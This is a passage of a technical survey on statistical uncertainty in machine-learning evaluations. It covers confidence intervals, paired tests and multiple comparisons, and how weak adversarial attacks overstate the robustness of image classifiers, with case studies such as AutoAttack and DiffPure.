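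Researchers disagree about whether the normal interval should be the default for language model evaluations. Miller (2024), of Anthropic, recommends it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and suggests printing the standard error in parentheses beneath every score. The paper treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger unseen population. The central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values are approximately normal, then justifies the interval for any test with many questions. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the metric is complicated.

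Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, objected that many newer tests are small. Specialised questions are expensive to write, so a benchmark may have only tens or hundreds of them. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and generated 200 artificial datasets for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval also contained it too rarely, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage even in the smaller datasets.

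Averaged over all accuracies, the normal interval misses 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, so Bowyer and colleagues' description of the result as "a fairly catastrophic failure" seems too strong. But coverage varies greatly with the true rate. With 100 prompts, the interval covers a true rate of 12% about 95% of the time and a true rate of 1% only 63% of the time. The criticism therefore matters a lot for attacks that rarely succeed, and very little for a robust accuracy of 70% on 10,000 images.

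The simulation also favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues tested other distributions too, and found that Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal interval.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal interval for tests with thousands of questions and deliberately avoid naming a minimum. Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. With 1,000 questions, a success rate of 12% has a normal interval of 10.0% to 14.0% and a Wilson interval of 10.1% to 14.2%.

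Later simulations support the critics on small samples. Anglin found the normal interval and the ordinary bootstrap the least accurate of the methods tested. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, and Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics below 15. The Wilson interval is therefore the better default for a plain success rate. It takes one line of code and agrees with the normal interval in large samples.

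### Groups of prompts and several seeds

None of the five methods works as it stands when the prompts come in families. Miller recommends a clustered standard error. The evaluator subtracts the average score $\bar s$ from every result $s_i$, adds up the deviations within each group $c$, and combines the squared group totals:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

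If results within a group tend to rise and fall together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller measured a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula.

The bootstrap has a counterpart in which the evaluator draws whole groups with replacement and keeps all the results in each group. Both methods need many groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, showed what happens without them, using school mathematics problems generated from templates. Each simulated test had 100 problems, but the number of templates varied:

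| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of score (points) | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, bootstrap over templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

A second experiment used the code repositories behind SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, as the groups. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, the interval from bootstrapping over repositories contained the true score 53% of the time. With 40 tasks from a single repository, coverage was zero, because every resample is that same repository and the interval has no width.

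A test with only a few groups cannot show how much groups differ, so the evaluator needs other data to estimate this. Qiu estimated the correlation between problems from the same template on separate data and got 0.74. For ten problems per template, the correction from the earlier patient example widens the ordinary interval by a factor of $\sqrt{1+9\times0.74}$, or 2.77. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated tests. The correction worked less well when a problem counted as solved after any success in 16 attempts, with coverage of only 76% for ten templates. It may also work less well for attack success rates that allow many attempts.

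When a model has been trained with several seeds, the evaluator can resample seeds and examples separately, keeping the result of every chosen seed on every chosen example. With five seeds, this underestimates the standard deviation due to seeds by about 11% on average, and the usual quantiles don't account for how imprecise a variance estimated from five values is. The crossed calculation given earlier, which uses a larger multiplier when there are few seeds, is safer.

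### Mixed models

A mixed model, the type of regression that NIST tried, describes all the sources of variation in one equation. For attacks on language models it might be

$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})}=\mu+u_{\text{prompt}}+v_{\text{seed}},$$

where $\mu$ sets the overall level, and $u$ and $v$ are random shifts for each prompt and seed. The evaluator fits the typical sizes of the shifts to the results of every attempt, then simulates new prompts and seeds to obtain an average success rate and its interval. The method handles unequal numbers of attempts, and it can include extra terms for prompt families or judges.

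The simulation step is needed because $\mu$ alone does not give the average. If $\mu=-3$ and the prompt shifts have a standard deviation of 2, a typical prompt has a 5% chance of success, but the average over prompts is 13%. The model also assumes a distribution for the shifts, usually normal, which fits badly if some prompts never work. With three or five seeds, the software may estimate the seed variance as zero, which only means there were too few data to measure it. Arawjo also notes that such models are hard to fit to small evaluations. They are worth using mainly for a large table of repeated attempts with missing entries.

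### Where batch quartiles still fit

All these intervals describe the precision of one score. Batch quartiles are still sensible when someone acts on each batch separately, as a hospital does when it screens scans in groups, or when a reader wants the typical range of results on tests of a given size. In both cases the batches should match the real ones in size and composition, and a separate standard error can describe the whole-set score.

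### Comparing two scores

Overlap between two interquartile ranges is not a test of whether two scores differ. Suppose two models withstand an attack on 48% and 52% of the same 10,000 images. With batches of 100, their interquartile ranges run from about 44.6% to 51.4% and from 48.6% to 55.4%, so they overlap substantially. Yet the 4-point gap between the scores is at least 5.7 standard errors unless the two models' results are negatively correlated. With few batches, the ranges can instead separate by chance. For success rates near 50%, three batches of 50 prompts give an average interquartile range of about 6 points, so two ranges separate once the rates differ by about that much. The standard error of the difference between two independent sets of 150 prompts is 5.8 points, so chance alone often produces such a gap.

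Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is also an unreliable way to compare scores. Two 95% intervals of equal width overlap until the scores differ by 3.9 times the standard error of a single score, but for independent scores, a difference of 2.8 standard errors is already significant at the 5% level. The evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference instead.

#### Separate test sets

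If the two attacks ran on different prompts, the variances add:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}.$$

Suppose we compare the attack that succeeded 12 times in 100 with a second attack that succeeded on 20 of 100 other prompts. The difference is 8 points, with a standard error of 5.2, or about 1.6 standard errors. For small sets like these, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing thousands of pairs of rates from the two beta distributions and computing the difference in each pair. These differences also give the probability that the second attack is better, which an ordinary confidence interval does not. With uniform priors, that probability is about 94% here.

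#### The same test set

Both attacks should meet the same examples whenever possible. Some prompts are hard for any attack, and some images are easy for any model to classify. When both scores come from the same examples, this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference. Miller recommends computing the difference $d_i$ on each example and treating those differences as a single sample:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

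When each example is scored 0 or 1, only the examples on which the two models disagree contribute to the difference in accuracy. Let $b$ be the number of examples that only model A gets right and $c$ the number that only model B gets right. The difference in accuracy over $n$ examples is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is close to $\sqrt{b+c}/n$ when the difference is small.

The exact McNemar test uses the same two counts. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, so the p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

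$$p=\min\left(1,\ 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\right).$$

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) follows this approach, with Wilson intervals for single rates and the exact McNemar test for pairs. Suppose the attacks with 12 and 20 successes had used the same 100 prompts, and that only the weaker attack succeeded on two of them and only the stronger one on ten. The McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.04. If the attacks had used separate sets of 100 prompts, the normal test would give 0.12.

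Bowyer and colleagues also propose a Bayesian method for paired results, but Arawjo found that it deteriorates beyond about 125 items. This is probably because the method draws 10,000 parameter values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data, and fewer of those values fit as the data grow. McNemar's test does not have this size limit.

When a metric is not an average over examples, the evaluator can pair reporting batches instead. In the earlier example, eight batches of 100 had robust accuracies of 41, 44, 46, 47, 49, 50, 52 and 55%. Suppose a second attack on the same batches, in the same order, leaves 40, 41, 44, 43, 49, 48, 51 and 52%. The interquartile ranges, 45.5% to 50.5% and 42.5% to 49.5%, overlap. But the second attack leaves accuracy equal or lower on every batch, and the differences average 2 points with a standard error of 0.46. A 95% interval with the multiplier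 for eight values runs from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Per-example results would work just as well here because the metric is accuracy, but the same steps apply to coverage.

### A gap of 0.7 points on 10,000 images

Suppose two models have robust accuracies of 70.7% and 70.0% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Treating the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.7\times0.3}{10{,}000}}\approx0.65\ \text{points},$$

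so the gap is about 1.1 standard errors. This is all that a reader can calculate from two published scores.

If the models disagree on 10% of the images, only the better one is right on 535 of them, and only the other on 465. The paired standard error is 0.32 points, and the gap becomes 2.2 standard errors. If they disagree on 20%, the counts are 1,035 and 965, the standard error is 0.45 points, and the gap is 1.6 standard errors. Whether the same two scores differ significantly can depend on the disagreement rate, which leaderboards rarely report. Two models with unrelated errors would disagree on about 42% of the images, which gives the unpaired result again.

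Even the favourable case is less secure than it looks. With 10% disagreement and a true gap of 0.7 points, a new set of 10,000 images would give a significant result only about 60% of the time. Miller gives a formula for planning such tests. To detect a gap $\delta$ with 80% probability at the 5% level,

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\mathrm{Var}(d_i)}{\delta^2},$$

where the variance is about equal to the share of disagreements. For a gap of 0.7 points this means 16,000 images with 10% disagreement and 32,000 with 20%.

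Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, lists ten models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The next table shows the gaps, in standard errors, between neighbouring models in the top eight of that list. The disagreement rates of 10% and 20% are assumptions.

| Robust accuracies | Gap (points) | Unpaired | Paired, 10% disagreement | Paired, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71.07 and 70.69% | 0.38 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
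| 70.69 and 66.56% | 4.13 | 6.3 | 13.1 | 9.2 |
| 66.56 and 66.10% | 0.46 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 66.10 and 65.87% | 0.23 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 65.87 and 64.58% | 1.29 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 64.58 and 63.89% | 0.69 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 63.89 and 63.38% | 0.51 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Only the 4.13-point gap is significant based on the published scores alone. With pairing, the 1.29-point gap is also significant at either assumed disagreement rate, and the 0.69-point gap only at the lower one. The other gaps would not be significant in any column. Anyone with enough computing power can replace the assumed rates with measured ones, because Croce and colleagues distribute more than 80 of the leaderboard's models for download.

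These standard errors apply to similar images in general, not to the fixed test set, and they leave out training seeds.

### Comparing many methods and picking the best

The top score on a leaderboard is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 models all have a true robust accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests each on its own 10,000 images. The best score will exceed 70% by about 0.9 points on average. If the models share a test set and each pair disagrees on 10% of the images, the best score will still exceed the group's average by about 0.4 points. An ordinary interval around the best score does not correct for this.

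The same problem affects tests. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if all were equally good, about nine or ten pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Holm's version loses less power. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. At 10% disagreement, two of the seven leaderboard gaps, those of 4.13 and 1.29 points, remain significant under Holm's version. The 0.69-point gap does not, because its p-value of 0.03 is above the threshold of 0.01.

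Comparisons that share test items are strongly correlated, and Arawjo considers Bonferroni too conservative for them. The evalstats software instead widens the intervals for all pairwise differences together and groups statistically tied models into bands. A leaderboard could do the same and give models in the same band a shared rank.

Testing the winner on separate examples removes the bias from selection, as it does when choosing among seeds. At the least, the paper should report how many methods, settings and seeds its authors tried.

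For attacks, the correction is unnecessary in one case, when an evaluator runs several on a deterministic classifier and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Each adversarial example is proof of a failure, so the result is not a matter of luck. The correction is still needed to claim that the attack with the highest average is the best in general.

### Two examples from 2026

Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) report uncertainty unusually clearly in *The Tokens Strike Back*, which proposes a method for steering text diffusion models away from unsafe text. These models refine a whole passage over many steps. In one test, they ran a jailbreak attack on 100 harmful requests with three generation seeds. One version of the method lowered the attack success rate from 51.7% to 42.7%, a paired difference of −9.0 points with a 95% interval of −15.7 to −2.3.

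To get the interval, they resampled the requests 5,000 times, keeping the three responses to each request together. They state that the standard deviation across seeds is not a confidence interval. They label their paired intervals on the main safety tests as conditional on the chosen settings and observed seeds. They chose those settings using 300 separate prompts.

The labels help a reader see that the interval does not cover new seeds and is not adjusted for multiple comparisons. The paper tests two versions of the method against two attacks on two models, which makes eight comparisons with an unmodified model. The interval implies a p-value of about 0.008, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.006. The improvement is promising but would benefit from a repeat of the experiment, and Yusuf and colleagues present it as specific to one attack.

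The list of leaderboard scores comes from a paper by Talluri, and the paper's own statistics are harder to trust. It proposes a quick check for gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead an attack and make the model look robust. The reported detection rate of 92% is based on 11 of 12 configurations, and its Wilson interval runs from 65% to 99%. Talluri also chose the detection threshold to reach that rate on known cases of masking, so the figure is probably too optimistic for new ones.

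The paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between a fast robustness measure and attack results, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.93, based on only ten models. In the printed scores, three of the 45 possible pairs of models are out of order, which gives a correlation of 0.87. The reported 0.82 may be an average over five random seeds. Talluri calibrated the measure's thresholds on the same ten models. The text describes a model with 70.69% robust accuracy as the state of the art, but the paper's table lists another at 71.07%.

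### A model results statement

The checklist for authors at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, covers most of what a reader needs. As reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), it asks authors to state which source of variation an error bar captures, how they calculated it and under what assumptions. They should also make clear whether it shows a standard deviation or a standard error. A comparison should add the disagreement counts and the number of methods tried. For the invented 0.7-point gap, the statement could read:

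"We attacked both models with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Robust accuracy was 70.7% for model A and 70.0% for model B, a paired difference of 0.7 points (95% normal interval 0.1 to 1.3). A alone was correct on 535 images and B alone on 465 (exact McNemar test, p = 0.03). The interval accounts for the choice of images but not for retraining (we had one training seed per model) or stronger attacks. We chose these two models before testing and compared no others."

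## Why a weak attack can have a narrow interval

The interval around the hypothetical 0.7-point gap accounted for the choice of test images, but not for the possibility that a stronger attack would find more adversarial examples. No interval built from the results of one attack can account for that. An attack that misses adversarial examples makes the model look more robust than it is, and this error can be many times larger than the standard error.

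### Three parts of a measured score

Take a deterministic model, and let $R$ be its true robust accuracy on images in general. Let $M_a$ be the share of images for which an adversarial example exists but attack $a$ fails to find one. Every image that survives the attack belongs to one of these two groups, so the score on $n$ images is

$$\hat R_a = R + M_a + e.$$

The last term is sampling noise. It averages zero, and its standard deviation is

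$$\sqrt{\frac{(R+M_a)(1-R-M_a)}{n}}.$$

This formula depends only on the sum of the true accuracy and the missed share. Suppose three models have true robust accuracies of 50%, 20% and 0%, and an attack misses 0%, 30% and 50% of the images respectively. All three models score about 50%, so we can't distinguish them from their counts of correct and incorrect images. They also have the same standard error of 0.5 points on 10,000 images, and the same interquartile range of about 6.7 points in batches of 100.

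Batch $k$ has the score $R+M_a+e_k$, so subtracting one batch's score from another's cancels the missed share $M_a$ and leaves only noise. The scatter between reruns doesn't reveal the missed share either. A new seed changes which adversarial examples the attack finds, but the scores still vary around a value that includes the missed share.

A weak attack can have a narrower interval than a strong one, because sampling noise is greatest when measured robust accuracy is 50% and shrinks as it approaches 100%. If true robust accuracy is 50%, a perfect attack on 10,000 images gives a standard error of 0.50 points. An attack that misses four fifths of the failures gives a measured accuracy of 90% and a standard error of 0.30 points.

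Comparisons between defences have the same problem. The measured gap between models A and B is the true gap plus the difference between their missed shares, plus noise. Testing both models on the same images reduces the noise but does not correct for an attack that works less well on one of them.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients fail to guide an attack to adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein (2020) give an extreme case in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier by Pang and colleagues with several attacks on the same 10,000 images, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered images was 93.52%. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

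| Attack | Robust accuracy | 95% interval | Interquartile range, batches of 100 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, cross-entropy loss | 89.48% | 88.9% to 90.1% | 4.1 |
| Square Attack (random search, no gradients) | 35.82% | 34.9% to 36.8% | 6.5 |
| Gradient attack, rescaled loss | 0.00% | 0% to 0.04% | 0 |

An evaluator who ran only the first attack would have seen half the batches score between about 87% and 92%, and practically none below 75%. These scores would have been close together but almost 90 points too high.

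The usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, can cause this failure. Let $z_i$ be the model's raw score for class $i$, $p_i$ the probability it assigns to that class, and $y$ the correct class. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla_x z_i.$$

If the model is extremely confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is nearly zero. With a gap of 110 between the two highest raw scores, the second-highest probability is about $10^{-48}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Dividing all the raw scores by 10 leaves every predicted label unchanged, but raises that probability to about $10^{-5}$ and gives the attack a usable gradient.

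Croce and Hein demonstrated this on another model, by Atzmon and colleagues, for which nearly all the gradient's components were zero until they rescaled the scores. Their alternative loss does the rescaling automatically. It divides the gap between the correct class and its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Multiplying all the raw scores by a constant does not change this ratio.

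A defence can also mask gradients without making the model more robust. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined a defence that alters each input image to increase the classifier's confidence in the label it already predicts. Apart from rare rounding effects, this cannot change the predicted label, so it cannot change true robust accuracy. Its developers nevertheless reported a robust accuracy of 79.2%. An attack that used only the predicted labels gave 66.6% with and without the defence. At least 12.6 points of the reported score therefore came from adversarial examples that the original evaluation missed.

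### What AutoAttack found in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. The robust accuracy they measured was lower than the published figure for all but one model, more than 10 points lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for 8 of those.

One of the smaller drops was in a CIFAR-10 model by Rice and colleagues, which fell from a reported 58% to 53.42% when Croce and Hein tested it on the whole test set. On 10,000 images the standard error is 0.5 points, so the fall is about nine standard errors. Croce and Hein warn that some published scores come from subsets, but the choice of images does not seem to explain this gap. Croce and Hein's own cross-entropy attack gave 57.00% on the full set. A year later, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, measured 57.98% on the same model with 20 steps of projected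 gradient descent. They appear to have used the full set too, since their accuracy on unaltered images matches the full-set figure to two decimal places. So 58% is about what an ordinary attack gives on all 10,000 images, and a better attack accounts for the fall.

Missed examples also changed the ranking of defences. A model by Zhang and Xu had a reported score of 68.7%, compared with 62.5% for one by Carmon and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, Zhang and Xu's model scored 36.45% and Carmon and colleagues' model scored 59.53%.

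Several of the papers proposed defences that make random choices at test time. For these defences, AutoAttack's results had standard deviations of at most 0.85 points over five runs, but were 5.9 to 37.7 points below the published scores.

### Hedge Defense, 2021 and 2022

Wu and colleagues proposed Hedge Defense, which alters an image before classifying it. The alteration takes 20 small steps that raise the sum of the losses for all classes. They argued that a wrong label is usually less stable than the correct one, so an attacked image should tend to return to its correct label.

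They mostly tested it by attacking the underlying classifier and then passing the altered images through the defence. They counted an image as broken if any of nine attacks succeeded. By this measure, the defence raised robust accuracy from 60.08% to 63.10% for the model by Carmon and colleagues, and from 63.22% to 65.70% for one by Gowal and colleagues. They repeated the evaluation three times for nine of their models, including the Carmon model but not this Gowal model, which they evaluated only once. The repeated evaluations had variances of around 0.1%, which they took to mean that the improvement was "stable and reliable".

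The attacks in every repetition ignored the defence, so the repetitions could measure the effect of the random starting points of the attacks and the defence, but not the effect of an attacker taking the defence into account. Wu and colleagues separately tested such an attack on the Carmon model, using projected gradient descent. It lowered robust accuracy only from 66.38% to 65.78%, and they concluded that the defence had withstood it.

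Croce and colleagues built a stronger attack in 2022. They computed gradients through a five-step version of the defence, averaged them over four random starting points, and used the rescaled loss with five target classes. They then tested the altered images on the full 20-step defence. The table gives their results on 1,000 images for three underlying classifiers. The last column counts an image as broken if either attack succeeded.

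| Classifier by | No defence | Defence, attack ignores it | Defence, worst of both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 63.0% | 65.9 ± 0.09% | 61.0 ± 0.14% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.2% | 65.5 ± 0.34% | 59.2 ± 0.32% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 45.0% | 54.1 ± 0.15% | 45.2 ± 0.28% |

Changing the attack lowered the scores by 5 to 9 points, many times the variation shown beside them, and the defence's apparent benefit disappeared for all three classifiers. The first result, a 2-point loss, suggests that the defence does harm, but this is somewhat uncertain with 1,000 images. If the defence changes the outcome on 5% to 10% of the images, the loss is between two and three standard errors.

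Hedge Defense was one of nine defences in the study that adjust the input or the model at test time. All nine had overstated scores, and four of them left the classifier less robust than it was on its own. The largest correction lowered a score from 65.07% to 12.6%.

### DiffPure, from 70.64% to about 46%

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to an incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to do this), and passes the cleaned image to a classifier. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.64 ± 0.39%, compared with 65.24% for the best earlier method with the same classifier architecture and no extra training data.

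The DiffPure evaluation used only 512 random test images because attacking DiffPure takes so much computation. The standard error for 512 images is 2.0 points, so the ±0.39 must cover a narrower source of variation, presumably differences between repeated runs. To check whether the subset was typical, the evaluation also ran AutoAttack on 11 other models and compared the results with RobustBench's scores on the full test set. Ten of the 11 models scored higher on the subset, by up to 3.0 points, and the average difference across all 11 was 1.2 points. The subset was therefore slightly easier than the full set, by an amount that chance would explain.

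This was a sensible check on sampling noise, but it could not measure how many adversarial examples the attack missed on DiffPure, because the other 11 models were ordinary classifiers whose gradients are easy to compute. DiffPure's gradients are hard to compute exactly because storing every denoising step takes a great deal of memory. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation, with an accuracy that depends on the numerical solver.

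Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a shortened denoising process. Its gradient is not exact for the full process either, but the program can compute it directly. They tested DiffPure on 512 images and reported means and standard deviations over five runs:

| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradient approximation that skips the purification step | 81.45 ± 1.51% |
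| Projected gradient descent, adjoint method | 74.38 ± 1.03% |
| AutoAttack, shortened process | 63.60 ± 0.81% |
| Projected gradient descent, shortened process | 46.84 ± 1.44% |

The weakest and strongest attacks have nearly the same standard deviation, so it does not show which attack is strong. Agreement between research groups did not show this either. Nie and colleagues had measured 81.40% with the kind of attack in the first row, almost exactly what Lee and Kim found, but both figures are about 35 points above the one in the last row.

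Other researchers soon reached similar figures with different methods. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported 46.88%. *ADBM* (2024) argued that earlier attacks on DiffPure were still inadequate, in one case because the attack did not compute the full gradient. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) gives the resulting estimate as 45.83%.

Even this agreement may not mean that the score has settled. Attacks on randomised defences usually average the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformation). *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this averaging makes attacks on purification ineffective, and that testing each altered image only once understates the risk. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) likewise blames inaccurate gradients and single-try tests, and concludes that purification collapses as a defence when the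 evaluation accounts for randomness and repeated submissions.

Liu and Wei found that purification moved slightly different images in nearly the same direction when the noise was fixed, with an average correlation of 0.93. The correlation fell to 0.22 when they fixed the image and varied the noise instead. A gradient computed under one noise draw is therefore a poor guide to what the defence will do under another.

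They also cite a 2025 evaluation in which DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 16.8% once the evaluators controlled the randomness. That figure should not simply replace 46%, because it applies to an attacker who knows the random numbers the defence will use. Croce and colleagues, for example, assume the attacker does not know them. For a randomised model, $R$ has no definite value until the evaluator specifies what the attacker knows and how many tries the attacker gets. If an altered image fools the model 20% of the time, an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

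### Ways to test an attack's strength

None of the following checks can prove that an attack found everything, but each can reveal some of what it missed.

#### More steps and restarts

The evaluator increases the number of steps, restarts the attack from new random points, and counts an image as broken if any restart succeeds. If the score keeps falling, the attack was too short. Croce and Hein found only one model whose published score they could not lower with AutoAttack. Its developers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each and reported 52.81%, compared with AutoAttack's 52.84%.

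The score can also settle at the wrong value. Suppose true robust accuracy is 40% and the attack always breaks another 30% of the images. Each restart has a 50% chance of breaking any image in a further 10%, but only a 0.1% chance for any image in the last 20%. The score is 65.0% after one restart, 60.2% after five, 59.8% after ten and 59.6% after twenty. It changes little after five restarts, but it is still almost 20 points too high.

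For example, DiffPure's reported robust accuracy was about 24 points too high, even though Nie and colleagues had increased the number of random draws per gradient until robust accuracy stopped falling. They had also made the solver's steps ten times smaller, which hardly changed the result, and verified the adjoint method on a one-dimensional problem with a known answer.

#### Different kinds of attack

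AutoAttack combines two gradient attacks with different losses, a third attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Any of these attacks can fail badly on its own. Across the 49 models, the gradient attack with cross-entropy loss was up to 89 points worse than the best of the four, and Square Attack was up to 70 points worse.

Taking the worst result for each image across attacks is better than taking the lowest accuracy from any single attack. On a model by Xiao and colleagues, the four attacks gave robust accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%. Together they reduced it to 18.50%, because some images resisted the strongest attack but not all of the others.

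This helps only if at least one attack suits the defence. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under projected gradient descent. If a model is randomised and enough attacks are tried, one may succeed on a given image by luck, so Croce and Hein averaged each attack's results over five runs before choosing the best attack for each image.

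A strong attack can also become weak when an evaluator uses it in a way its designers did not intend. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails. An evaluator who runs it on a robust classifier and passes the output to a defended version therefore tests the defence mostly on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues measured a score of 60.9% for one defence this way. When they passed on the altered images even where the attack had failed on the classifier, the score fell to 52.2%, below the undefended classifier's 53.9%.

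#### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adapted attack uses knowledge of how the defence works. Croce and colleagues recommend computing gradients through the whole defence where possible. If part of the defence has no usable gradient, the attacker can replace that part with an approximation. If the defence is random, the attacker can average over draws or fix the seed. They also recommend reusing adversarial examples that fool the underlying classifier, and trying attacks that need only the model's outputs.

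The adapted attack should lower robust accuracy more than a standard one does. If it lowers it less, the evaluator has probably built it badly. Wu and colleagues saw this when one of their first attacks on Hedge Defense raised robust accuracy to more than 80%.

The main difficulty is that no recipe covers every defence. Croce and colleagues studied nine defences, and the most effective attack differed from case to case. One defence made each prediction 518 times slower, which severely limits how many attacks an evaluator can try. An adaptive attack may also fail only because its designer missed the right idea.

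#### Planted adversarial examples

An evaluator can also test an attack on a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed such a test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They replace the network's final layer with a two-class layer, and train that layer to give one label to an image and points very close to it, and the other label to a chosen point within the perturbation budget. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists, so a sound attack should find one. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed the test.

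If an attack finds 150 of 200 planted examples, it misses a quarter of them. Neither batches nor reruns would have exposed this error. Finding all 200 is weaker evidence that the attack is strong, because the planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones, and the new final layer may remove the feature that masked the gradients.

#### Comparison with the best known result

RobustBench's column of lowest scores from other evaluations allows such a comparison at one budget. AttackBench makes one over a range of budgets. For each image it records the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found. These distances give a best known robust accuracy $R^*(\varepsilon)$ at every budget. Up to a largest budget $B$, the optimality of attack $a$ is

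$$\frac{\int_0^B\big(R_0-\hat R_a(\varepsilon)\big)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^B\big(R_0-R^*(\varepsilon)\big)\,d\varepsilon},$$

where $R_0$ is accuracy without an attack. Suppose the best known distances for three images are 1, 2 and 4, and one attack finds 1, 3 and 4. With $B=4$, the best known distances leave $3+2+0=5$ units of budget to spare and the attack leaves $3+1+0=4$, so its optimality is 80%.

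This measure shows when an attack performs worse than other attacks, even if its scores hardly vary between runs. An optimality of 100% means only that no other attack in the benchmark found a smaller perturbation. If gradient masking makes all of them fail, they can all still score well. A high average on existing models also does not guarantee that the attack will work on a new defence.

### When a wide spread is a warning

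Spread can still help identify problems with an attack. If robust accuracy is 45% from one starting point and 60% from another on the same images, the attack depends on the starting point and needs more restarts. Unusually wide variation between batches can also indicate a fault, such as an attack that weakens when the software processes many images together. But the evaluator has to keep the original attack batches to detect this, because shuffling the saved results hides it.

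The overlap between restarts is more informative than the scatter in their scores. Suppose two restarts each break 400 of 1,000 images. Both give a robust accuracy of 60%, with no variation at all. If they have only 320 broken images in common, they have together broken 480, and robust accuracy is at most 52%. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping by multiplying the two catches and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. Here that gives

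$$\frac{400\times400}{320}=500$$

breakable images, 20 more than the two restarts found. The estimate assumes that all breakable images are equally easy to find. Some are usually much harder than others, so it tends to be too low.

If both restarts break the same 400 images, the formula gives 400, which suggests that the attack missed nothing. An attack with useless gradients can produce this result by breaking the same few easy images every time and none of the others.
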